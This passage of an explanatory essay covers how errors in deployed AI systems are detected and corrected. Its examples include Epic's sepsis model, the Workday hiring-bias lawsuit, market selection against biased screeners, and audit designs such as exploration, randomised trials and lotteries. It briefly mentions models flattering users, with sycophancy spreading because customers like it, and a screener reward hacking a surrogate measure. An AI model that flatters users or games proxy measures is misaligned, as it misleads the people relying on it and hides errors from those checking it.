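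About 2,550 patients in the study had sepsis, or some 55 a week. By a standard approximation, 100 of them would have been enough to tell 0.63 from 0.76 with confidence. The hospital therefore had the necessary outcomes after two or three weeks, but the study came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the first hospital stays it covered. The formula leaves out the time it took to set up, run and publish the comparison, which accounted for nearly all of the delay.

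Other hospitals then got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, so in at least one place it did slightly worse than chance. With that much variation, a study at one hospital can't establish how well the model works at another. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues were still testing Epic's model in two county emergency departments in November 2024 (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The method of testing also matters, because many studies judge a model by each patient's highest score during the stay, which might come after doctors have already recognised the infection.

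Epic announced a rebuilt version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These figures are clearly better, though they come from different hospitals. The study also found that only a small share of flagged patients had sepsis and that staff received a great many alerts. This can happen even with a good AUC when the condition is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 40 of them along with 15 per cent of everyone else, about 142 of its 182 alerts are false. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Hospitals often install such tools without doing this.

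### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. He sued the company in February 2023. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* records that the judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let much of an amended one proceed that July. She relied partly on the timing of his rejections, some of which came outside office hours or within an hour of his application.

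In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin let other people aged 40 or over join the age claim if they had applied since September 2020. She reasoned that Workday's software either puts older applicants at a disadvantage or doesn't, so common evidence could settle the question for all of them. Workday replies that each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions. The dispute is over whether one shared error lies behind all the cases, which pooling them assumes.

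Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. That is more than 600,000 a day, enough to supply the 7,680 cases of the earlier example in under 20 minutes. Nobody knows how many of those rejections involved the AI features, and few people seem to be in a position to ask. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, think such lawsuits are rare because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

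The applicants who did sue had trouble getting the data. They asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the request. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, so attorney–client privilege protected it, and the results remain unknown. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no right to demand them from its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers too, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company that does so may find an error quickly while outsiders still cannot show that it exists.

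In June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the disputed claims continue, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In September the applicants asked her to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, describes their claim that the gap in rejections between Black and other applicants exceeds 18 standard deviations. If the analysis is sound, this is strong evidence that the gap isn't due to chance, but the gap could still be small, because the figure also depends on the number of applicants. If about 90 per cent of applicants were rejected, 18 standard deviations would be a gap of about 0.8 percentage points with a million applicants in each group, or 7.6 points with 10,000 in each. The figure alone also doesn't show whether the applicants were equally qualified.

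An order of 7 October confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to a second-hand report in Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider one. It argues that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the applicants had obtained didn't include it. It also says the applicants describe the same rejections and silences whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature.

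The nearly 500 employers without the features form a comparison group of a kind that disappears as adoption spreads. But comparing rejection rates at employers with and without the features would require the employers' own records, including applicants' ages, because statements from people who chose to sue can't establish those rates. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027, almost six and a half years after the start of the period the age claim covers.

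### After someone finds the error

Developers can repair a model very quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because one update corrects every copy. Repair takes longer when customers run their own installations. A hospital has to install the new sepsis model, test it and decide who receives the alerts. Checking that a repair worked also requires new outcomes, so the 100 employers would need another 14 months.

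Fixing an AI system does not change its past decisions, and the first difficulty in remedying them is finding the people they affected. Judge Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a group case in May 2025, and the court approved a plan for contacting people that December. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) reports that they had until 7 March 2026 to reply, nearly ten months after Lin's ruling. Workday now says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined.

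A firm that had stored each application, along with its score and the model version, could run the corrected model on the old files and see whose score changed. Rescoring 1.1 billion applications would cost around $12 million at the GPT-4o price mentioned earlier, about $10.50 per 1,000. But US rules generally require employers to keep applications for only a year, so many of the files may be gone if the error takes a long time to detect. Even where the files survive, the jobs have gone to other people, who have contracts and did nothing wrong. It may be possible to compensate the rejected applicants, but that wouldn't restore the years of experience they missed.

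People's habits can also outlast the error. Nurses who learned to dismiss the old model's false alarms may also dismiss correct alarms from the new model. A manager who has rarely met candidates with career breaks, because the screener removed them, may keep passing over such candidates after the screener is fixed. And if the employer trains its next screener on its past hiring records, that model can learn the old error from them, even though the developer has fixed the original model.

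## Whether competition removes firms with biased AI

All the ways of correcting an error described so far depend on someone noticing it, but competition might not. If a biased screener makes a firm less profitable, the firm may shrink while its rivals grow, and the bias would become rarer even if nobody worked out what had gone wrong.

### Selection without insight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. He argues that firms similarly survive by making a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

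The economist Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that a firm that behaves in the way that maximises returns, even if only by habit or chance, will earn the money to expand. A firm that doesn't will tend to lose resources and need outside money to stay open. Friedman thought this helped to justify the assumption that firms maximise returns, even though managers don't do the calculations.

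Gary Becker argued in 1957 that employers who want to avoid a group of workers lose money by doing so, for example by offering higher wages to other people. Kenneth Arrow concluded from this in 1973 that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*). Unlike Becker's employer, a firm with a biased screener may not know that it is discriminating, but competition could penalize both because both lose income.

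### How fast selection works

Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest their profits, and one uses a biased model that lowers its growth by *c* a year. (In earlier formulas *c* was a chance of correction or a share of outcomes seen.) After *t* years, the biased firm's size divided by its rival's is

e^(−*ct*)

For example, a firm with $100 million of capital might earn $10 million a year and grow by 10 per cent. If its weaker hires cost it the equivalent of 2 per cent of its $50 million wage bill, it earns $1 million less a year and grows by 9 per cent, so *c* is 1 per cent.

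| Growth lost each year | Time for the biased firm to fall to half its rival's size | Time for biased firms to fall from 99% to 50% of the market | Chance that the biased firm is larger after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never | 50% |
| 1% | 69 years | 460 years | 44% |
| 3% | 23 years | 153 years | 32% |
| 10% | 7 years | 46 years | 6% |

The last column allows for luck by assuming that the difference between the two firms' growth rates varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A bias that costs 1 per cent a year then makes little difference to which firm is ahead after a decade. Alchian gives a more extreme example, from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after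 ten years. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that its methods are good.

The third column shows what happens when a bias is already common. Biased firms still shrink relative to unbiased ones at the same rate, but the unbiased firms start with only 1 per cent of the market. If every firm uses the same model, *c* is zero no matter how much the bias costs them. Alchian compares competition to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

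### What selection needs

Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that competition can select only among types of behaviour that firms already have. The employers in the Stanford study used 42 hiring models between them, but that variety helps less if the models have similar biases.

A practice also has to last long enough for its cost to add up. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, describes large firms as following standard procedures for much of their everyday work, which would give competition something stable to act on. An AI screener can follow a procedure more consistently than staff. But if the developer replaces it after a year, a firm losing 1 percentage point of growth a year will have fallen only 1 per cent behind. The next version may have a different bias, in which case the first bias stops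 adding to the firm's losses.

New firms can help by hiring good people whom established firms overlook, but a new firm that rents the most popular AI screener will overlook the same people. Established firms may also have some protection from competitors. Friedman gave the example of the hypothesis that discrimination in an industry depends on how much monopoly power its firms have. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, describes William Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, because their institutional advantages shield them.

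Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation. He later recalled that in his models of a simple industry, the result depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson 1994) describes this work as an attempt to identify when selection would favour firms that maximise profit. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter called the selection argument a "crutch" for standard theory.

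In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson later simulated firms that follow rules instead of calculating the best choice. Collins, in *Nelson and Winter’s An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, gives three of their reasons why a poor rule can survive. An industry's history may favour it, no firm may ever discover the best rule, and the best rule may change as some firms grow and others shrink.

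Blume and Easley show that the last of these can even lead inefficient firms to drive out efficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between firms. In hiring, a change in wages could stop selection. Suppose most firms' screeners reject people with career breaks, so an unbiased firm can hire them for 10 per cent less than equally good workers without breaks. As that firm grows and others copy it, competition for these workers raises their pay. Once their pay matches everyone else's, the unbiased firms no longer have a cost advantage, and the remaining biased firms can stay in business without correcting their screeners.

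### Errors that someone else pays for

A screener can treat many people unfairly at almost no cost to the firm that uses it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and 200 of them would be excellent. The screener wrongly rejects 40 of the 200 because they took career breaks. The firm can still fill all ten jobs from the other 160, so *c* is close to zero. If the firm would otherwise have chosen at random from the 200, each of the 40 has lost a 5 per cent chance of a job.

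The firm would bear more of the loss if good applicants were scarce. A lender that refuses good customers also loses the interest they would have paid, and a rival can earn that interest by lending to them. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for lending than for jobs with many good applicants.

Some biases are profitable. If customers prefer to deal with one ethnic group, a firm that goes along with this preference may earn more, and Friedman's hypothesis made an exception for such cases. Pager also mentions theories in which race gives employers some information about productivity across a group, so a competitive firm might use race even though this misjudges many individuals. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of health needs raises a similar problem. An insurer could save money by overlooking sick people who generate few bills, at least if someone else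 pays for their later treatment. Competition could then help an insurer with a biased algorithm grow.

### Closures after a hiring audit

Pager's study provides the most direct evidence for Becker's prediction. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men, one Black, one Latino and one white, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men had similar social skills and appearance, and their fictitious résumés showed equal education and experience. White applicants got a callback or job offer 31 per cent of the time, Latino applicants 25 per cent and Black applicants 15 per cent.

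Pager later found 139 of these employers in a commercial database and checked which were still listed in 2010. Of the 33 that had treated the Black applicant worse, 36 per cent had closed, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. The employers that had discriminated had 2.8 times the odds of closing, or 2.9 times after she adjusted for number of employees, sales and industry.

Those percentages come to about 12 closures among the 33 employers that discriminated and 18 among the other 106. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.2 to 6.7. If two of the 12 had stayed open, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. One visit by three applicants is a crude test of an employer, since a manager who chose at random would sometimes have passed over the Black applicant. Such random misclassification would normally make the two groups'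 closure rates look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

If discrimination caused the whole difference and the closure rates continued, the ratio of discriminating employers to others would halve about every 16 years. But the period included the 2008 financial crisis, when unusually many businesses closed. Pager chose the period partly because a recession should make inefficiency more costly, so competition may remove discriminating employers more slowly in ordinary times. Nearly two thirds of the discriminating employers were still open in 2010.

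Pager does not claim that discrimination caused the closures. Many employers say they hire on a "gut feeling", and those who do may also invest badly or manage their money poorly. But a well-run firm can also end up with a biased AI screener by buying one from another company. If bad management caused the closures, that firm would face little risk of closing.

Studies of women's employment give mixed support to Becker's theory. Pager describes research by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002), who found that manufacturing plants with a higher proportion of women were more profitable, especially where the plants had market power. Becker's theory predicts this if women were paid less than their work was worth. But those plants didn't grow faster over five years, and ownership changes didn't support the theory either, though five years may have been too short. IndustryWeek's *Companies That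 Discriminate Fail (Eventually)* reports a 2014 finding by Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner that companies with fewer women than their industry's average tended to have lower survival rates.

Other economists have compared pay gaps before and after deregulation, which exposes protected firms to more competition. If Becker was right, women and minority workers should do relatively better afterwards. Pager cites such studies by Black and Strahan and by Peoples and Saunders, but thinks pay gaps are hard to interpret because many other things affect them. For example, a protected industry might have shared its high profits mainly with senior staff, most of them men. Deregulation would then reduce the men's pay and narrow the gap even if managers were as prejudiced as before and no firm closed.

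Evidence linking a firm's survival to the bias of its AI model is hard to find, and it may be too early for a study of this to be informative. Few firms can have used a language model to screen applicants for much longer than three years. If bias lowers a firm's growth by 1 percentage point a year, after three years the firm would be about 3 per cent smaller than an otherwise identical rival. Assuming the same amount of luck as earlier, detecting that difference would take about 1,000 matched pairs of firms.

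Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would measure the net effect of AI, not the effect of its bias. Suppose a screener saves enough staff time to add 2 points a year to a firm's growth, while its bias subtracts half a point. Firms that use it would still grow 1.5 points a year faster than firms that don't, and the bias would spread along with the screener. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes how biologists say harmful traits "hitchhike" when they spread alongside useful ones.

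### Selection among AI vendors

Selection could work much faster on the companies that sell AI systems, because a customer can change vendor without going out of business. Suppose two vendors start with the same number of customers, and one loses 30 per cent of its customers each year while the other loses 10 per cent. If neither gains any, the first will have less than half as many customers as the second after three years.

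Competition removes a bias only if customers leave because of it. When a coding assistant keeps writing programs that crash, its customers have an obvious reason to leave. An employer choosing an AI to screen job applicants can see its price, how quickly it works and whether managers like the people it shortlists, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Comparing the performance of people hired through two screeners could take an employer decades. A vendor with a cheap, biased screener may therefore win customers from a vendor with a better one.

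Buyers can find some biases by testing for them. An employer could run a name-swap audit on two competing screeners for a few hundred dollars each and choose the fairer one, but it has little commercial reason to do so if the bias doesn't cost it money. Vendors know more about their own products but may keep their test results private, as Workday did. A customer may be unwilling to switch when the biased tool is a small part of a larger system. A hospital that gets too many false sepsis alerts from Epic's model is more likely to turn off the alerts than to replace all its patient-record software.

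A firm that can't judge the products may copy successful firms. Alchian expected firms to imitate under uncertainty, partly because a manager who tries something new and fails has no excuse. If most firms choose the market leader by copying others, its popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

Investors can also keep a vendor going while it loses customers. Friedman took outside funding into account, and he and others have argued that capital markets would reinforce the selection of efficient firms. Blume and Easley note that investors with mistaken expectations may instead fund inefficient firms. How long those firms survive then depends on how long the investors' money lasts.

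Customers may also like a bias, as participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues liked sycophancy. A vendor that made its model less flattering could lose users to one that didn't, and flattery would spread more quickly if users switched faster.

General-purpose models also make it harder for competition to remove firms with biased AI, because a firm may choose a model for programming and then use it to screen applicants. Suppose the best coding model saves a firm $50,000 a year more than the next best, but its hiring bias costs the firm $10,000 a year. Even a firm that knew both figures would choose that model if it wanted only one. The vendor would then gain customers because of the fast feedback on code, and the model's hiring bias would affect more applicants.

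## Ways to create outcome feedback where it is slow or missing

Customers rarely leave a vendor over a hiring bias they can't see, so an organisation that wants to find such a bias usually has to produce the evidence itself. The right method depends on why the evidence is missing. A lender can't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, however long it waits, so it has to approve some applicants it would normally reject. A government that sees plenty of outcomes but can't tell what caused them needs a fair comparison.

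### Choosing some options in order to learn

The direct way to reveal hidden outcomes is exploration, which means deliberately choosing some options that look inferior in order to learn how they turn out. An algorithm can explore at random or concentrate on the options it has least evidence about. A common rule of the latter kind is the upper confidence bound:

score = predicted quality + *α* × uncertainty

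The number *α* sets how much the algorithm explores. If uncertainty is the standard error of the prediction and *α* is 1.96, the score is roughly the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 graduates of university A and hired 12 per cent of them, but has interviewed only 25 graduates of university B and hired two, or 8 per cent. An algorithm that used predicted quality alone would keep choosing A. With the bonus for uncertainty, A scores 15.2 per cent (12 + 3.2) and B scores 18.6 (8 + 10.6), so the firm interviews B's graduates next. If B's true rate is 8 per cent, its score will fall below A's after about 30 more interviews, and the firm will have made about one fewer hire than if it had kept interviewing A's graduates. If B's true rate is 15 per cent, the algorithm will probably keep choosing B, and the firm will have avoided the hot stove effect.

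In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this rule on 88,666 applications to a large US firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters had rejected about 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and a tenth of the interviews had led to a hire. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants whose education, experience or other details were unusual in the training data. The researchers retrained both algorithms after every 100 applicants.

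| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

An earlier version of the study included a third algorithm, which never retrained. According to MIT Sloan's *MIT Study finds design of hiring algorithm impacts quality and diversity* (2020), this algorithm cut the Black and Hispanic share to about 2 per cent.

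The algorithm with exploration therefore led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the one without it, but both did far better than the recruiters. The algorithm with exploration also did better than a quota. When Li and colleagues made the other algorithm choose people in proportion to the racial mix of applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent.

All of this was a test on historical applications and did not affect who was interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five. The researchers estimated the hiring rates by giving more weight to interviewed people who resembled the algorithms' choices. They saw no sign of either algorithm learning during the 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring algorithm detected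 the change much sooner than the other one.

A hire in this study means the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted, so exploration would not expose a bias the interviewers share. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. The algorithm also used race, which US law may not allow. Without information on race, ethnicity or gender, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24 to 14 per cent.

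The firm that explores pays for the extra interviews, but the vendor's other customers may benefit from what it learns. That may be one reason Li and colleagues found no reports of employers exploring in this way.

### Approving some loans at random

A simpler way for a lender to explore is to approve a few applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Of those borrowers, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39 per cent of the borrowers Monedo had accepted normally. Random approval therefore produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

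The comparison is flawed. Even if every applicant Monedo rejected had defaulted, the default rate for all its applicants would have been about 58 per cent, so the randomly approved group must have differed in some other way, perhaps because those loans came from a different period.

Monedo's random loans were most useful for testing its model. Estimates of the model's AUC based only on accepted borrowers were off by about 0.12, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A method that combined data on accepted and rejected applicants with prior estimates of the rejected applicants' risk reduced the error to about 0.01, but the researchers needed the random loans to measure that error. Reject inference, which adds guessed outcomes for rejected applicants to the training data, improved the model only modestly.

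The main objection to random lending is that a default can ruin the borrower as well as cost the lender money. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) discusses this danger and the question of who should decide how to balance present harms against future benefits. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that exploration sacrifices one person's well-being for the possible benefit of later people, and that the burden can fall unfairly on one group. An extra job interview is much easier to defend, since it takes an afternoon of the applicant's time and might lead to a job.

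*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) suggests giving every applicant a very small loan while the bank is learning. This limits the harm, but if nearly everyone can repay €50, the bank learns little about who could repay €5,000.

Another compromise is to vary the odds of approval. A lender might approve 10 per cent of the applicants just below its cut-off and 1 per cent of those further down, then count each approved person as 10 or 100 people respectively. This avoids the problem that made reweighting unreliable for bail records, because the lender set the odds and knows them exactly. But a single default in the 1 per cent group counts as 100, so estimates for that group are very noisy. If the lender excludes people who clearly can't afford a loan, it will learn nothing about them, but excluding them is probably still worthwhile.

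### Randomised rollouts and holdout groups

When outcomes are visible but have many causes, random assignment can separate the system's effect from the other causes. In a randomised rollout, a recession affects customers on the old and new versions alike, so any difference between the two groups comes from the new version or from chance. Full adoption would end this comparison, so a small random share of cases, perhaps 5 per cent, can continue without the system as a holdout group.

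If a new version of an AI changes 20 of its recommendations to a company's branches, the developer can separate the effects of the changes by choosing at random, for each recommendation at each branch, whether to use the old or the new one. The 20 changes then vary independently, so the same branches can provide evidence on all of them. A government can test changes to its job centres this way, but not changes to its interest rate, because the whole country shares one rate.

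Comparing two versions leaves some people with the worse one. In the earlier example, detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 12 per cent took about 3,840 cases in each group. If the new version is better, it would have prevented about 77 failures in the group that didn't get it.

Sometimes the two groups can't be kept separate. For example, a nurse who sees AI warnings for half her patients may start treating the other half differently. Researchers can randomise whole hospitals instead, but this requires more patients because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. By the formula used earlier for related forecasting questions, a trial with 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.02 between their outcomes needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

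Liu and colleagues describe two randomised trials in public services. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, using data to advise students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Another trial gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers, but they largely ignored it. The trial therefore provides evidence about the effect of introducing the tool, but not about the quality of its recommendations.

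### A randomised trial of a bail score

A court can't release defendants at random to see who commits a crime, but it can randomise which cases come with a recommendation to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a recommendation in only a random half of cases. It was based on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history. The judge could require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail, or release the defendant without it.

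The court still can't see what people required to post cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment avoids this problem.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 555 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 125 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

With the score, the judge makes 15 fewer releases that end in a new crime. The number of unnecessary demands for bail is unknown in both groups. But because the court assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released five fewer of them, so five more must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. In general,

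change in unnecessary bail = −(change in releases without a new crime)

Overall, the score prevents 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases if both kinds of mistake count equally. This calculation needs no assumption about why the judge demanded bail, so it works even if the judge reacted to something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

In the real trial, the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the overall rate of mistakes barely changed. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, so the final results could differ.

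Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the decisions had followed the score alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range, but it was narrow enough to show that following the score would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Decisions by Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, were also too harsh. These results don't contradict the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York, which came from a different algorithm and different judges.

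Randomising whether a judge sees an AI's risk score costs little, and the judge still decides every case. The main limit is that the trial measures only the difference the score makes. If the judge would demand bail from the same 100 harmless people with or without the score, the trial can't detect those mistakes.

### Early signs of slow outcomes

For slow outcomes, researchers can use a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the later result. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues combined several such measures in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They first use old data to predict the long-term outcome *Y* from a set of short-term measures *S*:

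index = E[*Y* | *S*]

Researchers then run an experiment, wait only for the short-term measures, and compare the average index in the two groups. The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and that the relationship between those measures and the outcome in the old data still holds.

Researchers could have used employment in the first year and a half of a job-training experiment in California to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

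Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new screener picks people who stay for at least a year. In its old records, 85 per cent of people who passed their three-month review stayed that long, as did 40 per cent of those who failed. The new screener raises the pass rate from 70 to 80 per cent. The index therefore predicts that the share staying for a year will rise by

10% × (85% − 40%) = 4.5 points

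from 71.5 to 76 per cent. But suppose the new screener achieves this by favouring confident people who impress their managers early and then leave for better jobs. If only 78 per cent of those who pass now stay for a year, the overall share falls to 70.4 per cent. The index predicted an improvement, but the new screener made things slightly worse.

In a well-known case of this kind, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of a higher risk of death. A trial reported in 1989 that patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo.

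Training the system to improve a surrogate also risks reward hacking, so the employer should keep following at least a random sample of its hires for the full year. The first results will still take a year, but they will show whether the employer can trust later surrogate results.

When people make a one-off decision, they can record short-term forecasts of its results. A bank that buys a competitor on an AI system's advice might write down a 90 per cent chance that it will move all the customers within six months and a 70 per cent chance that fewer than 5 per cent of them will leave by then. Checking these forecasts tests the reasoning behind a current decision, which training on archived events does not. Recording them takes only minutes and stops the executives from later believing they had expected whatever happened.

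The forecasts need to follow from the reasons for the decision, or people will choose easy ones. Even then, they can't show what would have happened without the purchase. A plan can also meet all its six-month targets and still fail after five years.

### Records that nobody keeps

Developers never learn of some outcomes that other people can easily see. Incident reporting systems let those people report them. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA and receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI would need comparable protection, since few nurses or recruiters will report a mistake if they expect to be blamed for it.

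Reports can reveal that a kind of error exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. If one model has 100 reports and another has 10, the first may have ten times as many users. People also can't report errors they don't notice. For example, a rejected applicant sees the rejection but not whether it was a mistake.

Appeals let rejected people challenge the decision. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to contest some decisions that a computer makes alone. But applicants have to do the work of appealing, and those who do are probably more confident or better informed than the rest. A firm can get a more representative picture by having staff review a random sample of all rejections. This takes staff time, and the reviewers may share the screener's bias.

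A lender can sometimes find out whether rejected applicants repaid other loans by buying their later records from a credit bureau, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this is unrealistic for some institutions. An employer could ask rejected applicants for permission to contact them a year later. However, those who did well may be more likely to reply, and success in another job is only indirect evidence of how they would have done in the one they applied for.

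Organisations can also pool their outcomes, as the 100 employers did in the example of detection latency. They don't have to share personal files. Each could send the developer just four numbers a month for each version of the screener: how many people it hired with and without the screener's advice, and how many of each group left within a year. Agreeing on definitions is the hard part, since one employer may count a redundancy as a failure and another may not. Firms may also be reluctant to show rivals how many staff they lose. Pooling still provides no outcomes for applicants whom every member rejected.

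### Legal duties to monitor

The law requires some companies to monitor their AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, including hiring screeners, will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes. They will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Employers that use these systems will have to monitor them, warn the provider of risks and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

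These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for hiring screeners and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Logs kept for only six months are deleted before many outcomes are known. An employer that judges its hires after a year, for example, can no longer link the results to the screener's scores. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

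Providers and employers pay for this monitoring and may pass the cost on to customers. The EU duties could reveal many errors, but they don't require anyone to hire or lend to the people a system rejects, so it will mostly remain unknown whether those people would have done the job well or repaid the loan.

### A design for a hiring screener

Suppose 20 employers use the same screener for customer-service jobs and suspect that it undervalues people with career breaks of five years or more. A paired audit could show that a break lowers the score, but not whether the lower score is justified. To find out, the employers need to see how well some rejected applicants can do the work.

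The screener gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and passes those who get at least 60. Each month, the employers hold a lottery among rejected applicants who scored between 40 and 59. They draw 100 people with career breaks and 100 without, matched by score. All 200 take the same paid half-day work test as applicants who passed the screener. The people marking the test don't know anyone's score or who came through the lottery, and everyone who passes the test gets an interview.

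If the screener treats career breaks correctly, people with and without breaks who have the same score should pass the test equally often. Suppose 70 per cent of those with breaks would pass, compared with 60 per cent of those without. By the formula used earlier for two failure rates, the employers need about 353 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap. Inviting 400 from each group leaves 360 if one in ten doesn't come, so the lottery runs for four months.

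| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The employers fix the test, the pass mark and the result that will trigger a correction. The developer saves a copy of the screener. |
| 1–4 | The employers run the lottery and the tests. |
| 5 | An outside analyst compares the two groups. |
| 6 | The developer corrects the screener and runs it on stored applications to see whose scores change. |
| 7–10 | The corrected screener goes into use, and the employers repeat the lottery with its scores. They invite people whom the old version wrongly rejected to apply again. |
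| 11 | The analyst checks whether the gap has gone. |
| 14–17 | The people hired through the first lottery complete their first year. |

The employers should put the trigger in their contract with the developer, because otherwise the developer could accept the result and do nothing. A reasonable trigger is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely above zero. With a gap of 10 points, the interval runs from about 3 to 17, so the employers would know that the screener undervalues career breaks but only roughly by how much. The second lottery is partly meant to catch a correction that goes too far.

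At $100 a test, each round of 800 invitations costs at most $80,000, or $4,000 per employer. The employers pay the applicants because they give up half a day. Some people who passed the screener may lose a job to someone picked by lottery.

The design tests for one suspected bias, and only among people who scored at least 40. Its work test is also a proxy for job performance. If the employers hire a third of those who pass, the first lottery leads to about 84 hires with career breaks and 72 without. The employers can use these hires' first-year results to check whether the test predicted job performance, but they could reliably detect a gap between the two groups only if it were about 21 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap in job performance would take about five rounds of the lottery. Including the year's wait for the final results, the process would last nearly three years, and by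 then the developer may well have replaced the screener.
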